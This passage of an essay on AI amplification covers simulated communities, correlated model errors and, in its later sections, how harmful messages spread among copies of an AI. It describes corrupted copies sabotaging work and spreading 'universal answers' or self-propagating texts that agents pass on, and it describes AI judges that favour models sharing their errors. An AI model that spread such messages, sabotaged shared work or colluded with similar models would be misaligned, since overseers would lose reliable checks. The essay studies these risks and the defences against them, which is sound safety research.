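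Three posts that agree can also mislead careful reasoners. Eyster and Rabin (2013), in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*, consider people who learn by watching others who all watched the same source. Suppose Anna finds evidence worth two points in favour of the first design and says so. Ben and Carla each read her post, and each has separate evidence worth one point against the design. Each subtracts one from Anna's two and posts that the design is one point ahead. A fourth reader now sees three posts supporting the design, although the evidence behind them is exactly balanced, at 2 − 1 − 1 = 0.

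To get this right, the fourth reader has to add Ben's and Carla's conclusions and subtract Anna's, because both already include hers. Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation, and they show that full rationality requires it in most natural arrangements other than single file. A reader is very unlikely to do this across a thread of 200 replies. If Ben and Carla had posted their own evidence as well as their conclusions, the reader could have added it up directly.

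### When exchange helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Everybody answered alone first. In the connected groups, people then saw their network neighbours' average answer and could revise their own answer twice.

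In some groups everybody had the same number of neighbours, so nobody had more influence than anyone else. The average answer in these groups became more accurate, because people whose first answers were good tended to change them less and so pulled the others towards the truth. In other groups one central person was connected to everybody else. The average moved towards that person's answer, which made it more or less accurate depending on where that answer lay.

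The four guesses show how much depends on who moves:

| After reading other guesses | New guesses | Average | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 90, 95, 120, 135 | 110 | 100 |
| All move halfway to the average | 100, 102.5, 115, 122.5 | 110 | 100 |
| Only the two least accurate move halfway to the average | 90, 95, 115, 122.5 | 105.6 | 32 |
| The others move halfway to the person who said 135 | 112.5, 115, 127.5, 135 | 122.5 | 506 |

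The third case depends on accurate people being harder to persuade. That is plausible when people guess the number of sweets in a jar, but it may not hold for other questions. On a question with a popular misconception, the people who are wrong may be the hardest to persuade. The last case is more worrying for a forum than for the laboratory, because voting and uneven participation tend to make a few people central even if the developers start everyone off equally.

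In these experiments people exchanged only numbers. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which people talked. At an event in Buenos Aires, 5,180 people first answered eight questions alone, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions briefly and tried to agree on an answer.

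The average of the groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of the individual answers. Averaging the answers of just four groups, 20 people in all, gave a more accurate result than averaging the whole crowd of thousands. Because the groups did not influence one another, combining their answers could still cancel out some of their errors, even though the members within each group influenced one another strongly. One person who knew roughly how tall a single floor is could also give the others a method, which they could not have learned from an average of numbers.

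These were factual questions that a friendly crowd with nothing at stake discussed for a minute or so. Many people know a little about such questions. The transit problem is more like the case of the lifts, where one person knows something crucial. Working in four separate groups is then a disadvantage, because three of them may not include a wheelchair user.

Open exchange is more clearly useful when people are building something and can see whether a change is an improvement. Medical Xpress (2014) reports on research by Wisdom and Goldstone in which copying helped people solve problems. According to Goldstone, people who copy your solution also try variations you would never have had time to try, and you can then copy the best of them. A transit timetable could improve this way if a program can measure the waiting times, but a forecast of passenger numbers could not, because nobody can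 tell which version is better until the trams are running.

### The dispute over communication among scientists

Philosophers have asked the same question about scientists by simulating communities of simple programs that gather and exchange evidence. In Kevin Zollman's models, communities with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better theory, because researchers stop testing a theory once it looks worse. For example, several cities might try out two kinds of lift. If the better kind has a run of bad luck and every city hears about it at once, they may all buy the other kind, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the news travels slowly, some cities keep the better lifts long enough to discover that they are better.

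Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later found that this result holds mainly when the difference between the theories is hard to detect. Angere and Olsson used a different model to draw a stronger lesson, that scientists should publish late and rarely. Hegselmann and Krause, however, found that groups that average their opinions can get close to the truth if everybody takes part.

Assaad, in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, suspected that the models disagree because they mean different things by communication. To test this, he gave ten simulated scientists the same true hypothesis and the same evidence, and let them communicate in different ways. Each did 100 tests, one per round. Between 51% and 90% of results pointed the right way, depending on how hard the question was. Each scientist had between two and eight neighbours, and after every test did one of the following:

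- kept the result private
- passed the raw result to the neighbours
- took the average of their own belief and the neighbours' mean belief
- told the neighbours only "true" or "false", which each neighbour counted as another test result

Sharing raw results worked best when everybody interpreted the evidence correctly, because it gave each scientist more data. A scientist with eight neighbours ends up with 900 results instead of 100. If 51% of results point the right way, the chance that most of a scientist's results do so rises from about 54% to about 71%. Averaging came second and was still better than not communicating.

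Exchanging verdicts was worse than not communicating at all, and it sometimes led the whole group to a false conclusion even when the evidence was strong. Suppose 60% of results point the right way. In about one run in six, most of the ten scientists will start with a misleading result and say "false". Their neighbours count each verdict as evidence and say "false" in the next round too. A scientist with eight neighbours who all say "false" receives eight points against the hypothesis each round and can gain at most one point for it from her own test, so later evidence has almost no effect.

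The order changed when Assaad made the scientists biased, so that each leaned a little towards or against the hypothesis whenever they read a result. On hard questions, sharing raw results became worse than sharing nothing, and averaging worked best. This follows from how he modelled bias. When 51% of results point the right way, a single favourable result is such weak evidence that about 30% of the scientists lean strongly enough to read it as unfavourable. The more results these scientists see, the more certain they become of the wrong answer. Averaging works better because opposite leans cancel out.

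The advice therefore depends on why the participants make mistakes. A group that lacks information should share its evidence, and a group whose members interpret the same evidence differently should compare conclusions as well. Copies of Hugh share the same biases, so averaging their conclusions would not reduce those biases. Assaad presents the simulation as a demonstration of what is possible, not as advice to real scientists, and the simulated scientists never exchange arguments or learn whom to trust. But the simulation shows the problem with a forum that counts votes as evidence, since an upvote or downvote also gives a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

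### Rules for a forum

The simplest rule is that people should answer alone before they read anything. The experiments by Becker and colleagues and by Navajas and colleagues both started this way. For the lift question, each participant would first write a private list of badly served riders, with reasons. The forum would then show all the lists together, so the wheelchair user's point would appear even if nobody asked her about it. The developers could also use the private lists to measure how alike their participants' mistakes are, which they can no longer do once everybody has talked.

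After that, participants could discuss the lists in several small groups that cannot see one another's discussions. Groups of five worked in Buenos Aires, though nobody has shown that five is the best size for longer tasks. The groups should then exchange objections and evidence before anybody combines their answers. Otherwise, if only one of four groups thinks of broken lifts, the other three will outvote it.

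Participants should include sources and original evidence in their posts, and mark which conclusions come from other posts. The forum should hide a post's score from each reader until they have judged it, and should not rank posts by early votes. It could instead show people unanswered objections, so that a lone objector would get a hearing even if her posts were unpopular. This would also reward people who object to everything, so developers would probably need to limit how many objections each person can raise.

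Some participants should keep working on an option after most of the group has rejected it, as the cities with the unlucky lifts should have done. Developers could assign this job in advance, since few people will volunteer to defend what looks like a mistake. The job is worthwhile when new evidence is still coming in, and much less so when the group already has all the evidence it will get.

Whoever writes the final answer has more influence than anyone else on the forum, like the person at the centre of Becker's networks, so the people whose posts the answer relies on should see the draft before it goes out. If the draft says that passengers who cannot climb stairs can make every journey, the wheelchair user can now object, and the writer has to change the sentence or explain why not.

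## Communities simulated by one AI model

In a simulated community, an AI system imitates a group of different people. A forum of real people works only while its members keep reading and replying. Amplification could require them to do this millions of times, so any large version would have to use AI imitations instead. If the imitations were good enough, developers could run a mixed group of any size for as long as they liked.

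### Who is in the proposals

The idea is older than HCH. A powerful AI system would need a goal, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people value. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) therefore defines the goal through a hypothetical process. One person, simulated from a complete model of their brain, works out what the AI system should aim for in an imaginary world with an unlimited computer. The AI system never has to run this process, only to reason about how it would probably turn out. Christiano did not consider this an adequate way to control AI, but it was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously end terribly.

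In *formalizing value extrapolation*, a forum discussion of the proposal, Christiano says the person would probably start by making themselves a pleasant place to work and creating a community to work with. Its members could be further copies of the same person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. One reader objected that this is far too hard for one person, who would have to create people who don't yet exist in that world, organise them, and stop everyone's values from drifting in the meantime. Another suspected that someone with total control of their surroundings would start by creating an attractive companion and never return to the problem.

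Even if the person succeeds, they choose who joins. If Hugh never thinks of passengers who cannot climb stairs, he has no reason to recreate one.

A later proposal, question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), also starts with one user. The user receives a file of random data, thinks for a day and sends back a reply. The AI system then has to work out what the user would have replied to a different file, such as one asking for a definition of human values. Each imagined reply can be included in the next imagined file, so the process can continue through a series of one-day intervals.

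The proposal's author suggests that developers could start with several people and let them talk to one another, perhaps by video. One reader thought that six months of the whole alignment community would be more likely to succeed than a few hours of one person, but would make other problems worse. The author also suggests asking 1,000 versions of the user slightly different questions at every step, in case one of them has an accident, such as spilling coffee on the keyboard. This protects well against accidents, but all 1,000 versions would still have the user's blind spots.

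| Proposal | People in the basic version | How others could join |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2012 definition | One | The first person recreates them |
| QACI | One, on many imagined days | Developers record several people at the start |
| HCH with AI imitations | One | The AI system learns to imitate a group |

In all three, a community of different people is an optional extra that nobody has worked out in detail.

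### One model behind every participant

Suppose developers do record many people and train one model to imitate them all. From its training text, the model has picked up that station lifts are out of service 1% of the time, when the true figure is 5%. Playing the maintenance engineer, it describes lifts as reliable. It gives the commuter the same opinion, and perhaps the wheelchair user too, although the real woman has spent many mornings stuck at broken lifts. If a journey needs four working lifts, the simulated community would expect about 96% of journeys to succeed, when only 81% do.

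As with the casino guesses, averaging does not remove this shared error. Suppose real people's forecasts of passenger numbers have independent errors, typically 10%, and the model adds a further error, typically 5%, that is the same for everyone it simulates. The average of 1,000 real people's forecasts would typically be off by about 0.3%, while the average of the simulated forecasts would be off by about 5.0%.

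Such an error is also hard to detect from outside. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on systems of many AI agents, describes how agents that fail in the same way can look exactly as if they are corroborating each other.

Different characters can still help, because a model often has knowledge that it doesn't use. A model asked to list badly served riders may leave out people who cannot climb stairs, but it will probably put them first if asked to write as a wheelchair user. A simulated community can therefore repair omissions when the model has the missing fact, but adding another character won't help if the model has the fact wrong or never had it.

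### Taylor's analysis of predicting HCH

Jessica Taylor, who discussed these ideas with Christiano, asked how well a limited AI system could predict HCH's answers. She began with the easier problem of predicting one person's answer to one question.

In Taylor's setup, the AI system has K predictors, none of them known to be reliable. When the predictors agree closely enough about a question, the system outputs a prediction. Otherwise it reports that the question is ambiguous, sees the real person's answer, and uses it to learn which predictors are better. If one of the predictors is right, the system needs roughly K/ε² answers from the person before its predictions come within ε of that predictor's. With 100 predictors and an ε of 0.1, this is on the order of 10,000 answers. Taylor called the assumptions "pretty sketchy", especially the one that some predictor is right, but she expected the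 basic picture to hold.

The trouble starts when a calculation uses two answers. Suppose that the person would answer 0 to one question and 1 to another, and the AI system does not know which is which. The best prediction for each question by itself is a 50% chance of 0 and a 50% chance of 1. If the system makes the two predictions separately, it gets this:

| First answer | Second answer | Sum | Probability for the real person | Probability with separate predictions |
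|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

The real sum is always 1. The separate predictions sum to 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so their sum is wrong half the time, although neither prediction could have been better on its own.

Something similar could happen with the transit designs. Hugh would build exactly one of them, and the AI system cannot tell which. In one branch of the tree, an imitation of Hugh decides whether to build the first design, and in another branch, an imitation decides whether to build the second. Half the time, the imitations will approve both or reject both. If a plan depends on 20 such pairs of answers, the chance that every pair is consistent is about one in a million.

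Taylor explains why learning which answers go together also fails. One predictor may treat the two answers as opposites, while another treats them as separate coin tosses. Both give 50% for either question alone, so no test with a single question can tell them apart. Testing both questions together would expose the second predictor fairly quickly. But HCH combines a vast number of answers, and even 30 yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers. A bad predictor could produce a harmful pattern in combinations that nobody will ever test. Taylor therefore gave up on predicting large computations made of calls to a person, at least with predictors that she could not trust.

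If the AI system doesn't know Bob's favourite colour, its imitation of Bob may say blue in one place and green in another. Taylor suggests thinking of the imitations as clones with slightly varied personalities, each drawn at random from the people Bob might be, given what the AI system knows about him. A tree of such clones would not predict what HCH would say, but the clones could still work together to produce something useful. The clones differ less when the AI system knows more about Bob. By her account, Christiano was also optimistic about the varied clones and pessimistic about predicting HCH itself.

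Unlike exact copies, the clones can think of things the real person would not. Suppose the AI system gives a 20% chance that Bob would think of passengers who cannot climb stairs. If the real Bob would not, no exact copy of him will either, but there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten clones will. However, the clones differ only where the AI system is uncertain about Bob, so they differ less as the imitation improves.

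Taylor proposes to control small errors in the tree by asking several clones each question and taking a majority vote. That would undo much of the advantage, since a majority of three clones would include the stairs only about 10% of the time. Developers would do better to collect every consideration any clone raises and take a vote only on questions with a single answer.

Taylor reports another idea of Christiano's for handling rare dangerous answers. The AI system takes the lowest probability that any credible predictor assigns to each answer, then scales the results so they add up to one. If three credible predictors put the chance that Bob sabotages the work at 0%, 0.1% and 5%, the clones will never sabotage it. The same rule would remove a rare good idea whenever one credible predictor assigns it a probability of zero.

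### Small flaws and vast amounts of work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of Christiano's approach, accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person. He writes in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do nice things. He asks how quickly this safety disappears as the imitation becomes less exact.

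Yudkowsky argues that the safety of an inexact imitation depends on how it differs from the original. An imitation that matched Christiano exactly, except for being five IQ points less intelligent, would be nearly as safe as he is. One that merely passes for human in conversation might not be, because it could differ in any way that people cannot detect. He compares it to a program that solves a Rubik's Cube but also makes the computer's memory send out phone signals, which testing the program's solutions would never reveal.

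He also thinks that imitating a person exactly is harder than surpassing them. It would be harder to build a Go program whose play scholars cannot distinguish from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than to build one that beats him. Developers who can imitate a person almost perfectly may therefore already have a system that is more capable than the person, with all the risks that brings.

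Small flaws matter more in a larger tree. The tree with ten levels described earlier holds about 1.1 billion imitations of Hugh. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, about 1,100 will fail. Voting could deal with this if the failures were independent. With three imitations at every position, the chance that two at the same position fail anywhere in the tree would be about 0.3%. But all three get the same question, so if that kind of question makes the model imitate Hugh badly, they will fail together. A tree that does a lot of unfamiliar work will also reach many questions unlike any that Hugh answered during training.

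Christiano replies that he never relied on perfect imitation, which he considers implausible. He wants a more capable overseer to check each system, with some insight into how the system chooses its actions, so that the overseer can recognise hidden side effects. He also wants methods for finding situations in which a system is likely to behave badly before it encounters them. He calls both problems hard, but sees no reason yet to be very pessimistic about them.

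Hubinger concedes more, agreeing that a model which only seems to behave like Bob, with no other guarantee, is unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. He hopes to find a kind of system that is really trying to imitate the amplified person and does so safely, and then to work out how training could produce it. In both replies, safety depends on unfinished research, so the objection still applies to any simulated community that developers could build by imitation alone.

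A community is also harder to imitate accurately than one person. If developers can record 10,000 days of work, they can record Hugh for all of them or 100 people for 100 days each. With less data on each person, the model has to fill more gaps with what it has learned about people in general, and it fills them the same way for everybody.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Developers could use one company's model to simulate the engineer and another's to simulate the wheelchair user. This helps only if the models fail on different questions.

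In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models had more errors in common when they came from the same company, shared an underlying design or were similar in size. Pairs of more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after a regression controlled for these three factors.

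A fair comparison has to allow for accuracy, because two good models agree often simply by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option.

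They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of the trend. Another possible explanation is that leaderboards contain some wrong answer keys. As models improve, these make up a larger share of their apparent errors, so good models that agree on the true answer will appear to share a mistake. The study used only multiple-choice questions, whereas participants in amplification mostly write free text.

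Goel and colleagues found a further problem for a community whose members check one another. They asked nine models to judge answers from 39 others without seeing the solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A large Qwen model scored a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%. An imitation of the maintenance engineer might likewise approve a false claim by the imitation of the commuter, because the same model produces both and they are likely to make similar mistakes.

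Forecasting questions avoid wrong answer keys because events settle them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models come from three different companies, and all are now well behind the best. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and the three pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Some models may have been trained on the outcomes, so Spiro removed the questions that all three got right with extreme confidence. The mean for the remaining 414 questions was 0.78. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

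The error correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share flaws. Spiro measures an error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose two forecasters both give 30% to every event in a set, and 30% of the events happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their errors have a correlation of 1 because they make the same error on every event. Some of the 0.77 therefore comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. The human range comes from earlier research and may not be directly comparable. Still, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

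Spiro also compared the models' biases with those of human forecasters in five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two sets of biases had a correlation of 0.87, and Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training text. Five areas provide only weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable for a simulated community, because its characters may all repeat the mistakes most common in writing.

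Newer studies found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so when the vote was wrong, some model usually had the right answer, as with the wheelchair user and the stairs. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item.

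### Giving one model several characters

The easiest way to vary a simulated community is to tell one model to answer as different characters, or personas. *More Is Not More* (2026) tested seven models with and without personas and found clearly more varied opinions with them, although in one setting the models produced fewer opinions in total, 204 per question instead of 338. A simple description of each persona brought the largest gain in variety. Further detail added little, and for some models it reduced the variety. Adding more personas covered more opinions than describing the existing ones more fully.

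A wider range of opinions is useful for listing badly served riders, but it doesn't guarantee that the characters make different mistakes. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured this for three personas of one model, an advocate, a domain expert and a sceptic, who checked whether evidence supported a claim. Across all the datasets, the advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's and 0.52 with the sceptic's. The correlation between the advocate and the sceptic fell to 0.29 and 0.38 on two of the harder datasets. The sceptic therefore sometimes contributed something different, but the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could use a veto, so the other two could decide the result by agreeing.

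Scepticism can also do harm when an answer is right. *MARS* (2025), a test of AI reviewers, gave some reviewers cautious personas and others aggressive ones. Across several sets of problems, the personas improved results only on a general-knowledge test, and only marginally. The aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers, and the model that combined the reviews then changed those answers. Nitarach's copies with different instructions also showed no visible gain on olympiad problems.

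*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) reports a better result on a task that depends more on interpretation, deciding which stories are alike. Of the two sets of personas it compared, the one with more distinct points of view was less accurate individually, but its errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46). Voting improved that set's accuracy more, bringing it to 75.3%, close to the other set's 76.0%. A vote that also mixed different models reached 75.8%, while the best individual scored 67.7%. Personas seem to help most when a question has several reasonable readings, and much less when the model has a fact wrong.

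### Choosing models for their differences

Mixing models can therefore work, but who developed a model is a poor guide to which ones to mix. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the two models with the most similar errors were a Gemma model and a Qwen model, which were more alike than two Qwen models of different sizes. The study also replaced a single AI judge with teams in which some models proposed verdicts and another audited them. Accuracy improved by 10 points with the team whose errors were least like the judge's (an error consistency of 0.34), but by only 3 points with the team whose errors were most like the judge's (0.65). The most useful difference came from pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with one that decided readily. The study tested only six teams, so this pattern needs further testing.

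*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) put 32 models on one panel and found that their votes were worth only about two independent ones. Replacing at most two models could make smaller panels both more accurate and more varied. The models removed ranked between first and sixth for individual accuracy, and their replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Some of the strongest models had been duplicating one another, much as candidates A, B and C did in the test of ten questions.

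*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) used a statistical procedure to learn how much weight to give each of 15 models on 94 prediction questions. The weights correlated with how independent a model's errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy. With only 15 models, the 0.48 correlation could be due to chance. Still, these studies together suggest that developers should select models the way they might select people, by testing which questions each one fails.

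No selection of models can help with a question that every available model gets wrong. These tests all compared models that answered as themselves or in invented roles, not imitations of particular people. They therefore don't show whether a hundred days of the engineer's recorded work would lead an imitation to make the same kinds of mistakes as the engineer or as the underlying model.

### Adding real people

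Another way to bring in different errors is to keep some real people in the group. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by an AI system. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate. An AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several human raters was right on 80.6%.

The AI rater answered every question 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. They gave human raters the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. On these sentences, the human raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the human verdicts came from people who could also see the evidence the AI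 system had found.

Search results and quotations helped the human raters, but when the assistant also displayed its verdict and confidence, the raters relied on the assistant too much. Even the search results and quotations alone stopped helping once the raters had more practice. For a community that mixes people and imitations, this is an argument for showing the people sources first and simulated opinions later, if at all.

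The arrangement also misses errors that the AI rater makes with confidence. Of its roughly 236 errors, about 125 were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, and no human rater's verdict counted for these. Like copies of Hugh, 50 attempts by one model can agree on a wrong answer. Developers who keep real people for the doubtful cases should therefore also send them a random sample of the confident ones. A sample of one in ten confident sentences would have included about 12 or 13 of the 125 errors, enough to reveal a problem.

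### Characters who change with the question

A simulated participant, unlike a real one, may become a different person depending on what it reads. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) study experiments in which researchers give a language model a short description of a user and have it simulate how the user responds to different AI systems. Suppose the user is described as a 30-year-old man. If a health coach discusses his training in technical terms, the model may simulate a serious athlete. If the coach speaks in general terms, the model may simulate someone who exercises less. The researcher believes the experiment shows how one man responds to two coaches, but each coach has in effect spoken to a different man.

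This happens because a language model fills in whatever the description omits, using the whole conversation. In a randomised trial with real people, a person's background is fixed before the treatment begins, but in the simulation the model infers the background from text that includes the treatment. Lin and colleagues write L for the description, X for the full person and A for the treatment. The problem is that P(X | A = 1, L) can differ from P(X | A = 0, L).

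They detect the drift by asking the simulated users about something the treatment could not have changed, such as their race. They then compare the answers under the two treatments using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose 60% of simulated passengers who have read a post about lifts report owning a car, but only 40% of those who have read one about fares do. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. Reading a post cannot change whether someone owns a car, so the posts have changed who is being simulated. Small samples can differ by chance, so a distance slightly above zero does not prove drift.

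The remedy is to add the missing details to the description and keep them the same under both treatments. This worked best when the details were relevant to the experiment. Less relevant details had mixed effects and sometimes made the bias worse.

On a simulated forum, the model might portray the wheelchair user as a campaigner in a thread about access and as a cautious accountant in a thread about the budget. If she then drops her objection to the plan, nobody can tell whether an argument persuaded her or the model replaced her with a more agreeable character. The developers' work in choosing participants for their judgement and values would also be wasted if the model didn't keep those traits consistent when the subject changed.

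The best way for developers to check the wheelchair user's imitation would be to withhold some of her recorded answers and compare them with the imitation's answers in several threads. The most informative questions would be those where her answers differ from the ones the model gives when it isn't imitating anyone. If she estimates lift failures at 5%, but the model gives 1% both by itself and when imitating her, then the simulated community has lost her knowledge of lift failures.

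## How harmful content spreads through a group

If a budget thread can turn the simulated wheelchair user into a cautious accountant, another text might make her stop working honestly for the group. Such a text is a harmful message, which Christiano calls an "attack". It could be a threat, a clever argument for sabotage, or a phrase that happens to trigger some quirk in the reader. Real people are vulnerable to such texts too, and a good imitation of a person will share that person's vulnerabilities.

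A harmful message does more damage than an ordinary false claim. A participant who has read a false claim that lifts rarely fail will give worse answers, but she will correct them when somebody shows her the fault records. If she has read a harmful message instead, she might hide the records, and she might also pass the message on.

### Where harmful messages come from

Some harmful messages are in the material a group receives with its question. Suppose the city asks the group to consider a 300-page submission from a lift manufacturer, and somebody has planted a harmful message on one page. Every participant who reads that page is at risk, even though everyone in the group has behaved well.

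A participant can also produce harmful content by chance. On the rare day when a copy has an urge to do harm, reliability amplification lets its honest neighbours outvote it, but this fails if the copy spends the day writing something that persuades them.

Memetic selection, the risk Hubinger hopes to rule out with instructions, can happen without bad intentions. Suppose a forum has 100 posts making the careful claim that one journey in five will fail, and one post making the exaggerated claim that the plan shuts disabled people out of the city. In each round, readers replace every careful post with one new careful post and every exaggerated post with an average of 1.5 exaggerated ones. After 12 rounds there are about 130 exaggerated posts and still 100 careful ones. Christiano worries about an extreme version, in which the patterns that spread through a group begin to pursue their own goals.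 He thinks this is probably solvable, but says researchers lack the tools to analyse it.

Experiments have already shown something like this selection. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied texts that lead AI agents to pass them on. The agents met in pairs, and the researchers wiped their conversations between meetings, so only what an agent had saved in its files could survive. Over ten such steps, some texts lost most of their original message but kept spreading just as well. One began by promoting American dominance and ended up describing the importance of the computer system that the agents ran on. Each agent retold the message in its own words, and the retellings preserved what led agents to pass it on.

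### One corrupted copy

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) describes the danger in a tree whose copies can read whatever they like. Once one copy is corrupted, it can try to corrupt others, and a larger tree has more copies in which the corruption could start.

In a tree with ten levels, an affected copy can pass harmful content to the one copy who asked it a question and to up to ten copies who answer its subquestions. A message that starts at the lowest level can reach the top in nine handovers. Any affected copy along the way can also send it into other branches by asking more questions.

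In a comment on Christiano's post about HCH, Vladimir Slepnev imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. The definition of HCH allows this, because it requires only that each copy answer as Hugh would after consulting the copies below. If those copies all return the universal answer, Hugh would return it too, so a tree in which everybody gives that answer meets the definition. Christiano replied that somebody has to rule out such bad solutions, and that he wouldn't count on the method to avoid them by itself.

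A finite tree has some protection because the copies at the bottom consult nobody. One of them would have to invent the universal answer, or find it in the question, before anyone else could repeat it. Training is more exposed because the AI system learns from answers that earlier versions of itself helped to write, so a universal answer that appeared once could return in every later round.

### Counting readers

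Suppose each affected participant shows a message to k new readers, and a share q of those readers are affected by it. The first participant then affects kq others on average, who together affect (kq)² more, and so on. If kq is below 1, the message eventually stops spreading, after affecting 1/(1 − kq) participants on average, including the first. If kq is above 1, it can keep spreading until there are no new readers left.

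| Readers (k) | Share convinced (q) | kq | New cases in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 32 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |

Even when kq is above 1, a message may die out by chance. If each affected participant has two readers and q is 0.6, kq is 1.2. The message still dies out in four cases out of nine, usually because the first few readers all resist it.

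Ideal copies in the same situation all respond alike, so q is either 0 or 1 for them. A message that convinces one copy will convince the rest, and it spreads if each copy has more than one new reader. AI imitations vary a little, and a copy with different notes may be harder to persuade, so in practice q would be near 1 for such a message. It would usually be lower in a mixed group.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a threshold of the same kind for AI agents that can also reject a claim before repeating it, or correct themselves later. They used six copies of the model grok-4.3 to test how the number of adoptions scales with the number of neighbours. In each of 36 invented problems, they planted a false answer with one copy and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. The average was 0.67 with two neighbours, 1.33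 with four and 1.67 with five, which is about a third of the neighbours in each case.

That third came from how the researchers designed the test. They told each copy how reliable its own source and its neighbour's report were, and the copies followed these numbers in all 420 decisions. In two of the six positions, the neighbour's report looked more reliable. The experiment therefore confirms that more neighbours mean more cases, but it doesn't measure how easily AI agents believe falsehoods. It also shows that spread can stop even when kq is above 1. With four or five neighbours, the false answer reached only a third of the other copies on average, because none of the rest would accept it.

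Adding readers does not always increase the risk. If each sender can send only a fixed number of messages, doubling the number of recipients halves what each one receives, and Niu and colleagues show that kq then stays the same. A forum lacks this protection, because a post takes the same effort to write whether ten people read it or ten thousand.

Removing links also deprives participants of opinions they need. In an example by Niu and colleagues, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own and takes a majority vote of its own opinion and its neighbours'. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. If the agents are too easily persuaded, errors will also multiply in every network with that many links. The calculation assumes that opinions are independent. Copies of Hugh would tend to make the same mistakes, so they would gain much less accuracy from the same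 16 links, but a harmful message could still spread through all of them.

The kq model also treats each reading as a separate chance to persuade, but repetition may matter. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that beliefs spread further among AI agents in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, than in random ones. Some agents apparently resist a claim from one neighbour but accept it when several repeat it. A close-knit team of access specialists might therefore be at more risk than we would expect from the number of readers.

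### Security amplification

A vote cannot stop a message that convinces every voter. Christiano's answer is to arrange the work so that no participant ever reads such a message. He calls this security amplification, the problem of combining participants into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. In outline, it works like this:

1. Give every possible question a complexity score. Let A be the score of the simplest harmful message, and B the highest score among questions that are too simple to split. The method needs B to be lower than A.
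2. When a complex question arrives, let no participant read all of it. Participants see small pieces, or pointers to pieces, and ask simpler questions about them.
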